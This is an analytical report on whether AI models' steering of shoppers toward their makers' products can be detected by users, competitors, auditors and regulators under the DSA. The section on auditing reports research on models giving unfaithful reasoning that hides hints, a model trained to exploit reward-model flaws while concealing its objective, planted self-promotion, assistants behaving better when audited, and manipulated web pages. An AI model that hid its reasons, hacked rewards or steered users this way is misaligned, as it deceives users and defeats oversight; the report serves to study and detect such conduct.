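Someone who asks for product advice twice a week makes 104 requests a year. The table shows how long that person would need to detect self-preferencing if they put every request to both assistants.

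| Share of recommendations that go to the maker's products (neutral share: 20%) | Requests per assistant | Time at two requests a week |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,090 | 10½ years |
| 30% | 290 | Nearly 3 years |
| 40% | 80 | 9 months |
| 60% | 20 | 10 weeks |

Persuasion as strong as in the e-book experiment would therefore show up within a few months in the records of anyone who kept them. Detecting mild steering would take about 530 requests, or five years, even if the user knew that the fair rate was exactly 20% and needed no second assistant for comparison, and the maker will have replaced the model several times by then.

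Mild steering can still be profitable for the maker. An extra five percentage points on 104 requests is about five more sales a year. If the maker earns 80 cents on each, that comes to the €4 per user in the earlier example.

The calculation also overstates how easily users could detect self-preferencing, because it assumes that they know who owns every brand and always ask for similar kinds of products. A real user might ask about suitcases, headphones and cat food, and the maker's products might deserve 40% of the recommendations in one category and none in another.

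## Whether users leave

No one seems to have studied whether people leave an assistant after they catch it favouring its maker's products. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on search engines, records of card payments for assistants, and a weekend in February 2026 when many Americans deleted ChatGPT.

### Paying people to leave Google

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested why so few people leave Google. In spring 2024, the researchers recruited American desktop users from an online survey panel, and 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final sample is the 1,461 who kept it for two months. About 96% of them used Google for most of their searches, and the researchers randomly divided these Google users into four groups.

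| Group | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | Bing's share stayed at about 1% |
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 1.2% chose to switch to Bing |
| Switch bonus | Offered most people $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again without payment | 58% switched for $10, and 33% of those stayed with Bing |
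| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 81% accepted, and two months later they still used Bing for 46% of their searches |

The researchers made users in the active-choice group choose a search engine and helped them change the setting, so these users had no reason to stay with Google out of habit. Nearly all of them picked Google anyway. Allcott and colleagues estimate that less than a cent would compensate the typical user for the effort of switching, so Google was right that users could easily switch to a competitor.

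But most of these people had little experience of Bing. A third of those who tried it for two weeks stayed. When the researchers later asked some of them why, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected. Leaving was easy, so the obstacle was that people didn't know they had a good alternative.

In the default-change group, 42% of those still using Bing after two months said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much trouble, while 38% said they preferred it. So roughly a fifth of the people who had accepted $10 to use Bing for two days were still using it because of inattention or the effort of switching back. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users are permanently inattentive, with a plausible range of 20% to 41%.

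That much inattention wouldn't be enough to protect an assistant that steers its users. In the earlier invented example, steering stopped being profitable once more than 8% of users left over it, and two-thirds of users think about their choice from time to time. But they would still need some sign of the steering to leave over it.

Many of them also cared little which search engine they used. Offering $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%. Offering $25 raised it only to 74%, so some people would have turned down even more money. A company that worsens its service would first lose the users who barely care which service they use, and it might keep those with strong preferences even after giving them a lot of bad advice.

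The participants take paid surveys, so they may respond to money more readily than other people do. They were also younger and better educated than American adults overall, and the experiment didn't cover phones, where switching may be harder. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

### When the results got worse

Part of the experiment tested what happens when a service secretly gets worse. For about half of the Google users who had accepted $10 to try Bing, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary results, moving the best links on each page to the bottom. Like hidden steering, this gave people worse results without telling them, but it was neither self-preferencing nor paid promotion because it favored nobody's products.

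People noticed that the results were poor. They rated Bing's links and overall quality significantly lower than the other participants did, and clicked the top link far less often. But when they later chose a search engine freely, Bing's share was only 3.4 percentage points lower, which could easily be due to chance.

This result is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because the data are also consistent with a fall of up to nine points. Only about a third of people would have stayed with Bing anyway, so a fall of 3.4 points means losing one in ten of them and a fall of nine points means losing more than one in four, a difference that would matter a great deal to an assistant's maker.

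The participants also had no memory of a better Bing. Before the experiment, they expected its results to be almost as bad as the researchers made them, so the worsened version mostly confirmed their expectations. If an assistant started steering its regular users, they would have earlier, honest answers to compare with the new ones. They might react more strongly, provided that the change was large or sudden enough to remember.

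Google's own experiments supported the same conclusion. Allcott and colleagues report that the US court relied on them in finding that Google would lose little revenue if its quality fell. A company that can make its product worse without losing money has market power, for the same reason as one that can raise its price.

A search engine could lose some users to bad results and still keep its revenue steady by earning more from the rest. When Allcott and colleagues reversed Bing's results, the share of searches in which people clicked an advertisement roughly doubled, from 1.7% to 3.6%. A short experiment can also miss people who leave gradually over several years.

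If worse answers push people toward advertisements, some of the users who stay become more valuable to the maker. This is more worrying than mere loyalty would be, because it gives the maker a further reason to steer. The doubling also supports the earlier suspicion that an assistant with advertisements below its answers could profit from leaving people undecided.

### People who stop paying for assistants

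People leave paid assistants much more readily than they leave Google. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, measured this with anonymised American card payments from January 2021 to April 2026. The records came from the payments company Fiserv and covered 174 million consumers. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, the researchers excluded rarely used cards by keeping only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million consumers.

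In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of the four large providers' services. The table shows how many first-time subscribers were still paying later. Most of the figures come from Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*. The one-year figures for xAI and Google come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026).

| Provider | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year |
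|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | about 45% |
| xAI | about 65% | about 50% | about 40% | about 33% |
| Anthropic | about 65% | about 50% | about 40% | about 30% |
| Google | lowest of the four | lowest of the four | lowest of the four | about 25% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 20% to 45% after one year, so Google's figure may be lower than 25%. In the same data, Netflix and Spotify kept about 70% of their subscribers for a year.

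Egan and colleagues see this as a sign that switching is easy and that consumers don't find the services very different. Someone who likes OpenAI's product tends to like Anthropic's too. More people switch when a company releases a major new model. 凤凰网 reports that in the month when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, switching to that company from other providers rose by about 25%.

So subscribers do respond to quality, at least when a company publicizes it heavily. A company that releases a new model pays to advertise it because the company gains when users switch. Hidden steering gets no such publicity, because companies don't hold launch events for slightly fairer recommendations.

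The card records show that payments stopped, but not why. A former subscriber may have moved to a competitor, gone back to the free version of the same assistant or lost interest in AI. The records may also miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores, so someone who only changed how they paid could look like someone who left. Two of the researchers sit on Fiserv's advisory council, and one of them is also a paid consultant to the company, though he says it didn't direct the study.

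Paying users are probably less likely to leave than data on first-time subscribers suggests, because many first-time subscribers are only trying the product. YipitData, a market-research company, followed Americans who were already paying for ChatGPT in December 2025. After six months, about 80% of those who didn't also pay for Claude were still subscribed, compared with 55% of new OpenAI subscribers in the card data. Of those who paid for both, 72.5% kept ChatGPT. YipitData's panel relies on emailed receipts and may miss some cancellations, but the lower figure for people who paid for both fits the idea that using several assistants makes it easier to leave any one of them.

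Only departures caused by steering count toward L, so high turnover doesn't by itself restrain steering. If OpenAI loses 55% of its new subscribers within a year for other reasons, it could hardly detect an extra 1.35% in its figures. It would have to give steered advice to one random group of users and honest advice to another, then compare how many of each left. A maker that steered by accident might never learn that it was driving customers away.

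Turnover also reduces what the maker stands to lose. If the percentages in the table fall steadily between the dates shown, the average new subscriber pays for about seven of the first twelve months at OpenAI and between five and six at Anthropic. At €20 a month, OpenAI receives about €140 from that subscriber, compared with €240 for a full year. A customer who will probably cancel within a year offers less of the future profit that, according to Klein and Leffler, keeps a seller honest.

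### If steering were as visible as a price

Subscribers are very sensitive to price. According to Faisal, Egan and colleagues' model implies that if a provider raised its price by 10%, demand would fall by 46%. This estimate can be used to work out roughly how many subscribers would have to notice steering before it became unprofitable.

Suppose a subscriber pays €240 a year and steering costs them €4 a year in worse purchases, all of which goes to the maker. If subscribers saw that cost as clearly as the subscription fee, it would be like a price rise of 1.7%. On the model's estimate, about 7.7% of them would leave. The maker would lose €18 in fees per subscriber to gain €4, so it wouldn't steer.

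If only some subscribers notice the steering, the loss shrinks in proportion, and steering becomes profitable once fewer than about 22% notice. In the e-book experiment, the average detection score was 17.9% when the chatbot promoted sponsored books and 9.5% when it was also told to conceal this. By that measure, steering would be profitable in both cases, though only narrowly in the first.

If steering wastes users' money, far fewer of them need to notice it for the threat of switching to deter it. Suppose the subscriber overpays by €20 a year and the maker still earns only €4, perhaps because the house-brand suitcase costs more to make. The subscriber then has five times as much reason to leave, and the steering is deterred if about 4% of subscribers notice it. Competition should therefore be much better at preventing steering that costs users far more than it earns the maker than steering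 that takes a few euros from each user.

These figures are rough. They treat the whole subscription fee as profit, and if only half of it were profit, twice as many people would have to notice. They also assume that people react to a hidden cost as they would to a higher price. Someone who discovers that their assistant has been serving someone else's interests might cancel over much less than €4. But some participants in the experiment with the two Murakami novels noticed the steering and followed it anyway.

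### The ChatGPT uninstalls of February 2026

In February 2026, many ChatGPT users had a reason to leave that they didn't have to detect themselves. On 27 February, Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon because it objected to its AI being used for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, with red lines similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

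The next day, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app 295% more often than on Friday, Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, using data from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

Large percentage increases in uninstalls can involve a small share of users. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but part of the drop may have been an ordinary weekend lull, since the number of users was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Website visits fell more, to 17% below the previous week. An Instagram account called quitGPT gained about 10,000 followers, which is very few compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT.

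ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high for at least two months. According to Futurism, they were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. But ChatGPT also had 78% more monthly users in April than a year earlier (Bonifield, 2026). If both figures cover the same countries, the average user was only about 30% more likely to uninstall the app that April than the April before. ChatGPT was still growing, though more slowly than in January, when the yearly growth rate was 168%.

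Claude's gains lasted longer than the burst of uninstalls. Its share of the US chatbot-app market rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Gemini stayed at about 25%. Claude gained more share than ChatGPT lost, so some of its new users must have come from elsewhere.

The Pentagon deal can't explain all of this. Three weeks before the deal, Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's web traffic had fallen for two months in a row before recovering in January. Anthropic had also released a new model, Claude 4.6, and run Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Claude was 42nd in the App Store before those ads ran, according to Fortune (2026).

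The Super Bowl campaign doesn't contradict the theory that large rivals keep quiet about a hidden source of income when they all have it, because OpenAI had announced its advertisements and Claude had none.

The episode gives a rough idea of what a scandal about self-preferencing might cost a maker. In the earlier example, a user was worth €200 over four years and a year of steering earned €4. If exposure drove away 2% of users for good, as the fall in daily users would suggest, the maker would lose €4 per user, so steering would be profitable unless the maker were caught every year. ChatGPT's market share fell by about 16% of its January level. If exposure drove away that many users, steering would lose money if the yearly chance of being caught exceeded about 13%.

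The higher figure probably overstates the loss even from the Pentagon deal, since it includes people who left for other reasons and people who never used ChatGPT but joined the market through Claude. A scandal about luggage would probably drive away fewer users. It was widely known who had signed the Pentagon contract, and the same news story named an alternative that had refused the military's terms. Deleting the app was also a way to take a political stand, which few people would feel a need to do over luggage.

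### People who don't pay

Most users of assistants don't pay for them, so the card records and receipts don't show whether they leave. Free users don't see the monthly charge that gives subscribers a regular reason to ask whether the assistant is worth it. But they also have nothing to cancel, so they can try a competitor without giving anything up.

This may explain why two studies seem to conflict on whether assistants take customers from each other. Egan and colleagues found that subscribers switch around major releases. A paper described by the University of Maryland's Smith School used app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It found that major launches tended to enlarge the whole market, with little sign that they took users from competitors. Both findings can be true if people add free apps but replace paid ones. But Egan and colleagues also found that paying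 for several services at once is common, though it has become less common as the models have become more capable.

A free user with two assistant apps may keep both and move only their shopping questions from the first to the second. This could hurt the company that makes the first app if the app earns most of its money from steering and advertisements, though the company would also save the cost of answering those questions.

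Even when people have several assistant apps, a few apps get most of the use. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, even though Claude topped the App Store that quarter, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. People who open a second assistant once a month won't learn much about the first by comparing the two.

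Users may never have chosen the assistant that came with their phone. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that operating-system defaults shape which mobile assistants Americans use. The survey doesn't really support the headline, because it asked only whether people had used each tool at least once. Its finding that 83% of those who had used a dedicated AI platform had used ChatGPT shows where people start, but not whether they stay.

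The default-change group in the search experiment is better evidence about built-in assistants. Those participants had agreed to the new default, and many still forgot to reverse it. Someone whose phone came with an assistant has even less reason to think about it. A phone maker or operating-system owner that also sells products or runs a shop could therefore steer its users with less risk of losing them than a company whose customers sought it out and pay for it.

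### What makes leaving harder

The search experiment found that people lose almost nothing by changing their browser's search engine, partly because a search engine needs very little information about its users to be useful. Someone who switched assistants would have to supply their shoe size, allergies and writing style again. This loss grows with use, so the most loyal customers lose the most by leaving. They also make the most purchases, so they are the most profitable to steer.

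Connected accounts also make leaving harder. An agent that books travel may need access to the user's email, calendar and payment card, and setting up each connection again takes some time and trust. Companies that own the accounts have an advantage. At the start of 2026, Google began connecting Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). Someone who leaves Gemini keeps their Gmail account but may lose an assistant that can read it.

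So far this hasn't kept subscribers with Google, which had the lowest retention of the four providers. But the data end in April 2026, only a few months after the feature began to appear. Some subscribers counted as lost may also have continued with the free version of Gemini, where Google could still steer them.

An assistant's memory of the user makes self-preferencing harder to detect, as well as making the assistant harder to leave. A new assistant without that memory will give more generic advice, so it may look worse in a side-by-side test even if it is more honest. The user also can't easily tell whether the old assistant recommended its maker's own brand of suitcase because it remembered that the zip broke on their last one or because its maker profits from the sale.

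### What makes leaving easier

Memory import reduces the first of these obstacles to switching by letting people take what one assistant has stored about them to another. Claude had recently introduced such a feature when ChatGPT's critics were looking for an alternative, and Lee suggests it may have helped turn new users into paying ones. Lee's figures can't separate the feature's effect from that of the news.

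The feature is most useful if the old assistant's maker cooperates. A user can still ask the old assistant to write down what it remembers and paste the answer into the new one, but the answer may be incomplete and may preserve the effects of past steering. If the old assistant sold someone three house-brand bags and recorded that they like the brand, the new assistant could keep recommending it to match that recorded preference. A list of purchases with no conclusions about the user's taste would be safer to import.

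Regulators are trying to reduce the advantage of default assistants. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open Android to competing AI services, a decision Google is appealing. The order could remove a real reason to stay with the phone's own assistant, because a rival is of limited use if it can't work properly with other apps. But it doesn't help users who are content with the assistant that came with the phone and don't suspect it of self-preferencing.

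The United Kingdom plans choice screens that include assistants, which would ask people to pick a service from a list instead of giving them a default. Evidence from search suggests this may have little effect. Based on their search experiment, Allcott and colleagues predict that showing a choice screen when people first install Chrome would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Google's choice screen on Android phones in the EU also had a small effect. Choice screens can also help the market leader. In the experiment, 14% of the Bing users asked to make an active choice switched to Google.

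Choice screens may be more effective for assistants, because more people have tried several of them and already know that the alternatives are good. But a choice screen doesn't show which assistants favor their makers' products. Users who pick the most familiar name will mostly pick the market leader, regardless of what it recommends.

The timing of a choice screen seems to matter more than the screen itself. In Allcott and colleagues' model, if a regulator made Bing the default on every browser and showed people a choice screen only after they had used it for a while, Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points and consumers would be about as well off as before. Making Bing the permanent default would shift far more users, but it would cost the average consumer $73 a year because of inattention.

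A similar policy for assistants could give people a few weeks with a second assistant before they choose, so they could compare the two on their own shopping. This would be much more intrusive than giving them a list of names. A regulator would have to decide which assistant everyone tries first, and if it chose one that steered users, it would be sending customers to that company.

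## Whether auditors and regulators can see what users cannot

An auditor can ask an assistant a thousand times to recommend a suitcase, which no ordinary buyer will do, and a regulator can demand the instructions that the assistant's maker wrote for it. But both have to prove more than a suspicious user does. They have to show that the assistant would have ranked its maker's suitcase lower if it had been another company's product, and frequent recommendations alone don't show that.

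### The same suitcase with a different owner

Haupt builds his definition of self-preferencing around this comparison. Ownership may affect a product's rank only by changing how likely the user is to choose the product. If buyers like the house brand because it arrives the next day, the assistant may rank it higher for that reason. But if two suitcases are equally likely to sell, it must not matter which one belongs to the assistant's maker. In symbols, leaving out the competing offers, which Haupt holds fixed:

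A ⊥ R | Y′

Here A records whether the product belongs to the maker, R is its place in the ranking, and Y′ is the predicted chance that the user will choose it in each possible place. The formula means that once an auditor knows Y′, knowing A doesn't help predict R. The predictions also have to be accurate. If the predicted chance is 12%, about 12% of users should choose the product.

In Haupt's example, a shop's page has one prominent box. Among offers with similar listings, shoppers click the shop's own offers 12% of the time when they are in the box, and other sellers' offers 10% of the time. This gap could reflect quality that the listings don't show. Haupt would therefore have the shop fill the box at random from offers with the same predicted appeal. If the gap disappears, the extra clicks reflected merit rather than ownership.

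The same reasoning works for an assistant that has to put one of two suitcases first. In this invented example, 1,000 people ask for a cabin suitcase:

| Suitcase the user is likelier to buy | Requests | House brand first, fair ranking | House brand first, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House brand | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Both equally | 300 | 150 | 240 |
| Rival | 200 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 770 |

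An auditor who expected each suitcase to come first half the time would count 270 undeserved first places for the house brand. By Haupt's definition, only 120 were undeserved, because the house brand deserved 650 of its first places.

The hard part is filling in the first column. An auditor can't work it out from past sales, because people tend to buy what the assistant puts first. Haupt prefers to randomise the ranking for a small share of requests, such as 0.01%, and see what people choose. An assistant with ten million users who each ask for product advice twice a week handles about a billion such requests a year, so this would produce about 104,000 random rankings. Confirming that people buy one suitcase 12% of the time and another 10% of the time takes about 3,800 showings of each, by the formula used earlier for the patient user, so a year's sample would be enough for about 13 such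 comparisons. Statisticians can get more from the sample by pooling similar products, but they then have to assume that the products really are similar.

Some features also reveal who owns a product. Suppose the assistant's ranking never mentions ownership but adds points for "ships from our warehouse". If nearly every house-brand suitcase ships from there and few others do, the assistant's maker has still favoured its own brand. Haupt calls such features proxies. He would require the maker to measure how closely each feature tracks ownership and to set a limit in advance. A feature above the limit could affect the ranking only by helping to predict what buyers will choose. Fast delivery would then count only as much as buyers care about it. The limit matters a great deal, however, and under Haupt's proposal the maker chooses it.

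Haupt writes that his definition applies unchanged to AI agents, but it measures a product's appeal by what users do, such as clicking or buying, and an assistant can influence that through persuasion. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots that pushed certain books more than doubled the share of people who chose those books. If an assistant promotes the house brand, more people will buy it, its predicted appeal will rise, and the definition will then allow the assistant to rank it first. An auditor could avoid this by measuring appeal with neutral descriptions, or by counting returns and complaints as well as sales.

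To run Haupt's test, an auditor needs a log of every request, with the products the system considered, its predictions, the features it used, who owned each product and what the user did. Only the company has this data. Under the DMA's ranking rule, the Commission can avoid most of this work because it doesn't have to show that the favoured service harmed anybody.

Outsiders can imitate the test by giving a model two listings and swapping the names, much as Song and colleagues did with shopping sites. This is fairly easy through the interface that companies provide for software developers (the API), where outsiders control what the model sees, but shoppers don't use that interface.

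### Asking the same question three times

The most careful test of what shoppers see is *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, the team, led by researchers at Maastricht University, audited the product advice of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. They didn't test for self-preferencing, but they measured several things that anyone testing for it needs to know.

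The researchers took 117 questions about physical products that real people had typed into chatbots, and kept the spelling mistakes. Half the questions were no more than eight words long. The researchers put each question three times to each of five systems: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the developer versions of both, and Google Search. They got 1,536 responses. Google Search produced a usable AI Overview in only 134 of 351 attempts.

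The answers varied a lot between attempts. The table shows the overlap between two answers to the same question, as a share of everything that appeared in either.

| Service | Products in common | Source websites in common |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.8% | 26.0% |
| Gemini | 28.7% | 29.8% |
| AI Overviews | 42.1% | 45.9% |

Two lists of five products score 11% if they share one product and 25% if they share two, so ChatGPT's score is equivalent to sharing between one and two products. ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from Google's AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

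ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Users who ask only once therefore get a confident recommendation and cannot tell that a second attempt might produce a different one.

Because the answers vary so much, an auditor needs many of them to show favouritism. With 351 answers from each of two assistants, an auditor could reliably detect a difference between 20% and about 29%, but not the difference between 20% and 25% in the earlier example. Even this estimate is optimistic, because an auditor learns less from three answers to one question than from answers to three different questions. Adding questions is therefore usually better than repeating old ones, although the auditor needs some repetition to see how much answers to the same question vary.

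Auditors can easily send more requests. The researchers sent 336 of their Google searches in one day. At that pace, a script would take a little over three days to send the 1,090 requests per assistant that would take a patient user more than ten years.

The second finding is a bigger problem for auditors, because the website and developer versions of the same assistant used mostly different source websites. The researchers sent each question to the website and then, a fraction of a second after capturing the answer, to the developer version. On average, the two versions of ChatGPT had 12.0% of their source websites in common, and the two versions of Gemini had 14.8%. The two ChatGPT versions shared no source websites in 60.9% of comparisons.

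The differences were also systematic. ChatGPT's developer version cited manufacturers' sites more often, while the public website relied more on technology publications. An auditor who used only the developer version might overestimate how much ChatGPT relies on manufacturers' claims when it answers ordinary users. The researchers can't say why the versions differ, because the public website didn't reveal which model it was running. ChatGPT named a model when asked, but they couldn't check the answer.

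Most of the experiments on sponsored products and brand preferences described earlier used developer versions or downloadable models. These experiments are still good evidence of what models can do, but if an authority relied on them in court, the company would probably reply that no consumer saw the answers they recorded.

A legal case needs records from the product people actually use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues saved pages, screenshots and the data exchanged between the browser and the company. A buyer who complains months later probably has none of these records and may be unable to get the same recommendation again.

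An auditor who tests the public website sees only what the assistant shows to that kind of visitor. The researchers used a new browser profile for each chatbot question and didn't log in, so the assistants had no memory of them. A maker that steers only customers who have trusted it for years would pass such a test. A maker might also detect audits and behave better during them, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests. The researchers routed their requests through household internet connections in the Netherlands, which would have made the requests harder to single out.

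### Asking the assistant for its reasons

The quickest audit would be to ask the assistant why it recommended the house brand. Many models also write out their reasoning before the answer, called a chain of thought, and an auditor could search it for mentions of who owns the product. But this works only if the text is faithful, meaning that it shows what actually led to the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and nudged them toward particular answers. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A". In another, the user mentioned which answer they thought was right. The nudges lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations the researchers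 read that supported the nudged answers, only one mentioned the nudge.

Those models are old and weren't trained to reason at length. Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones, so an auditor shouldn't treat a long, careful comparison of suitcases as a sign of honesty.

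Another experiment in the same paper more closely resembles an assistant trained to increase sales. The researchers rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. A model that had learned to recommend the house brand because sales were rewarded might likewise cite the quality of the wheels as its reason.

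None of these experiments involved shopping. Exam questions with a hint may also be an unusually hard test, because the model can use the hint without working through the question. When a model needs many written steps to solve a problem, its reasoning probably shows more of what it is doing. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

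A model's reasoning is still worth reading. If it mentions an instruction to promote the house brand, the auditor has evidence against the company and knows what to ask for next. Reasoning that discusses only product features, such as zips and wheels, is very little evidence that the company did nothing wrong.

### Searching for a planted bias

Researchers have also tested auditors directly by hiding a tendency in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. For example, the scoring system supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model.

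Three of the four teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and the experiment can't show whether the model's internals or its training data helped the successful teams more. Still, it suggests that an auditor who can only ask questions may miss something that an auditor with more access would find.

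*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test and complicates that conclusion. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that the model doesn't disclose when asked. One of the behaviours is self-promotion. An automated investigator searched for the behaviours with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools for questioning them from outside, especially ones that used other models to write many varied questions.

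Detection depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents describing it were easier to catch than models that had learned it from examples of it, and extra training against confessing made detection harder still. A shopping assistant that had picked up favouritism from thousands of sales conversations would be more like the models that learned from examples.

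An auditor looking for self-preferencing has a large advantage over the people in these tests, who didn't know what they were looking for. The auditor knows who made the assistant and can usually find out which brands the maker owns, so the search begins with a specific suspicion. But finding that a model favors its maker's brands doesn't show why it does. The model may be repeating claims from the web. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulated web pages got one model to recommend a chosen product or service in 31.4% of tests, but never worked on another model.

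### What the company's files can show

A company's written instructions and contracts can reveal things that questioning cannot, however extensive. The table lists what outsiders could find for different kinds of steering and which records would help explain it.

| How the steering happens | What outside tests could show | Records to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | The assistant recommends the house brand more often than other assistants do | Current and past instructions, and who approved them |
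| Leaving out other shops | Some shops almost never appear | Logs of the shops searched and the products returned |
| Bias from training | The house brand does well even when the user asks for neutrality | Training examples and any sales targets |
| Payment from a seller | The seller's products appear unusually often | Contracts and invoices |

The logs in the second row matter because outsiders can't easily see what an assistant leaves out. ChatGPT's developer version gives some indication of how much users don't see. In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, its searches returned an average of about 37 pages per question, but its answers cited only about three. Gemini's developer version didn't reveal all the pages it found. Even a complete list wouldn't show which pages influenced the recommendation.

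Documents can also show what the company intended. If its own experiments showed that a change sent more buyers to the house brand and led to more returns, and managers kept the change anyway, the company can hardly call the result an accident. Bias from training is harder to prove this way, because there may be no document showing that anyone chose it. In that case, the auditor would need the logs and a test like Haupt's.

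An authority can obtain only the records a company has kept, and the company may have replaced the model before a case begins. The authority therefore needs the power to order companies to keep their models, instructions and logs before it knows whether anything is wrong.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU will soon have powers of this kind over ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how online services handle illegal content and risks to society. The designation applies to search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates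 ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

In the text of the DSA published by the Council of the EU (2022), different people get different kinds of access.

| Who | What they can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | A searchable record of advertisements, including who paid, whom they targeted and how many people they reached | Covers only advertising |
| Independent researchers | Data that is already public on the service, in real time where possible | Nothing from behind the screen |
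| Vetted researchers | Internal data needed to study "systemic risks" | The national regulator has to approve each request |
| Yearly auditors | All relevant data and premises, and answers to their questions | They check compliance with the DSA, which doesn't ban self-preferencing |
| European Commission | Databases, algorithms, business records and explanations from staff | Only for enforcing the DSA |

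The record of advertisements should help researchers check whether brands that pay OpenAI also do unusually well in ChatGPT's ordinary answers. OpenAI expanded advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, so there will be ads to compare with those answers. The record will do little to expose self-preferencing, because the DSA counts something as an advertisement only if the service is paid to promote it, and a company can recommend its own products without any payment.

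Vetted researchers are best placed to run a test like Haupt's, because they can request data that outsiders can't collect. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. Requests for ChatGPT data go through Ireland's media regulator. OpenAI could ask for changes to a request if the data would expose trade secrets, and it would call its ranking method and hidden instructions trade secrets. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

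The researchers also need to show that favouritism in shopping advice is a systemic risk. The Commission's announcement lists several such risks, including harm to minors and to elections, but doesn't mention shopping. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the category includes risks to consumers who buy online. If regulators agree, OpenAI would have to assess and reduce that risk, and auditors could check whether it had done so.

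The independence rule would shut out the people who have most often found bias. A luggage brand that suspects ChatGPT of leaving it out can't become a vetted researcher. Several of the people who tested Google's local search box in 2015 worked for Yelp, so they would probably not qualify either. A competitor would have to persuade independent academics to investigate.

The yearly auditors see much more than outsiders do, but OpenAI pays them. The law tries to limit this conflict of interest. An auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. It must also explain in its report anything it couldn't audit. These rules are stricter than those in Warner's draft for the bodies that would certify agents, but an auditor still wants the client to hire it again the next year.

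If the first audit comes at the end of the first year, in January 2028, OpenAI will have another three months to publish it and may remove confidential passages from the public version.

The Commission has the strongest powers. It can enter offices, copy records and question staff. It can also order a company to retain documents, which would help if OpenAI replaced a model before an investigation ended. It can demand information from other businesses that may know about a suspected breach, so it could ask a luggage brand what it paid and what it got in return. It can fine a company up to 1% of its yearly income or turnover for giving false or misleading information, and up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA's main rules.

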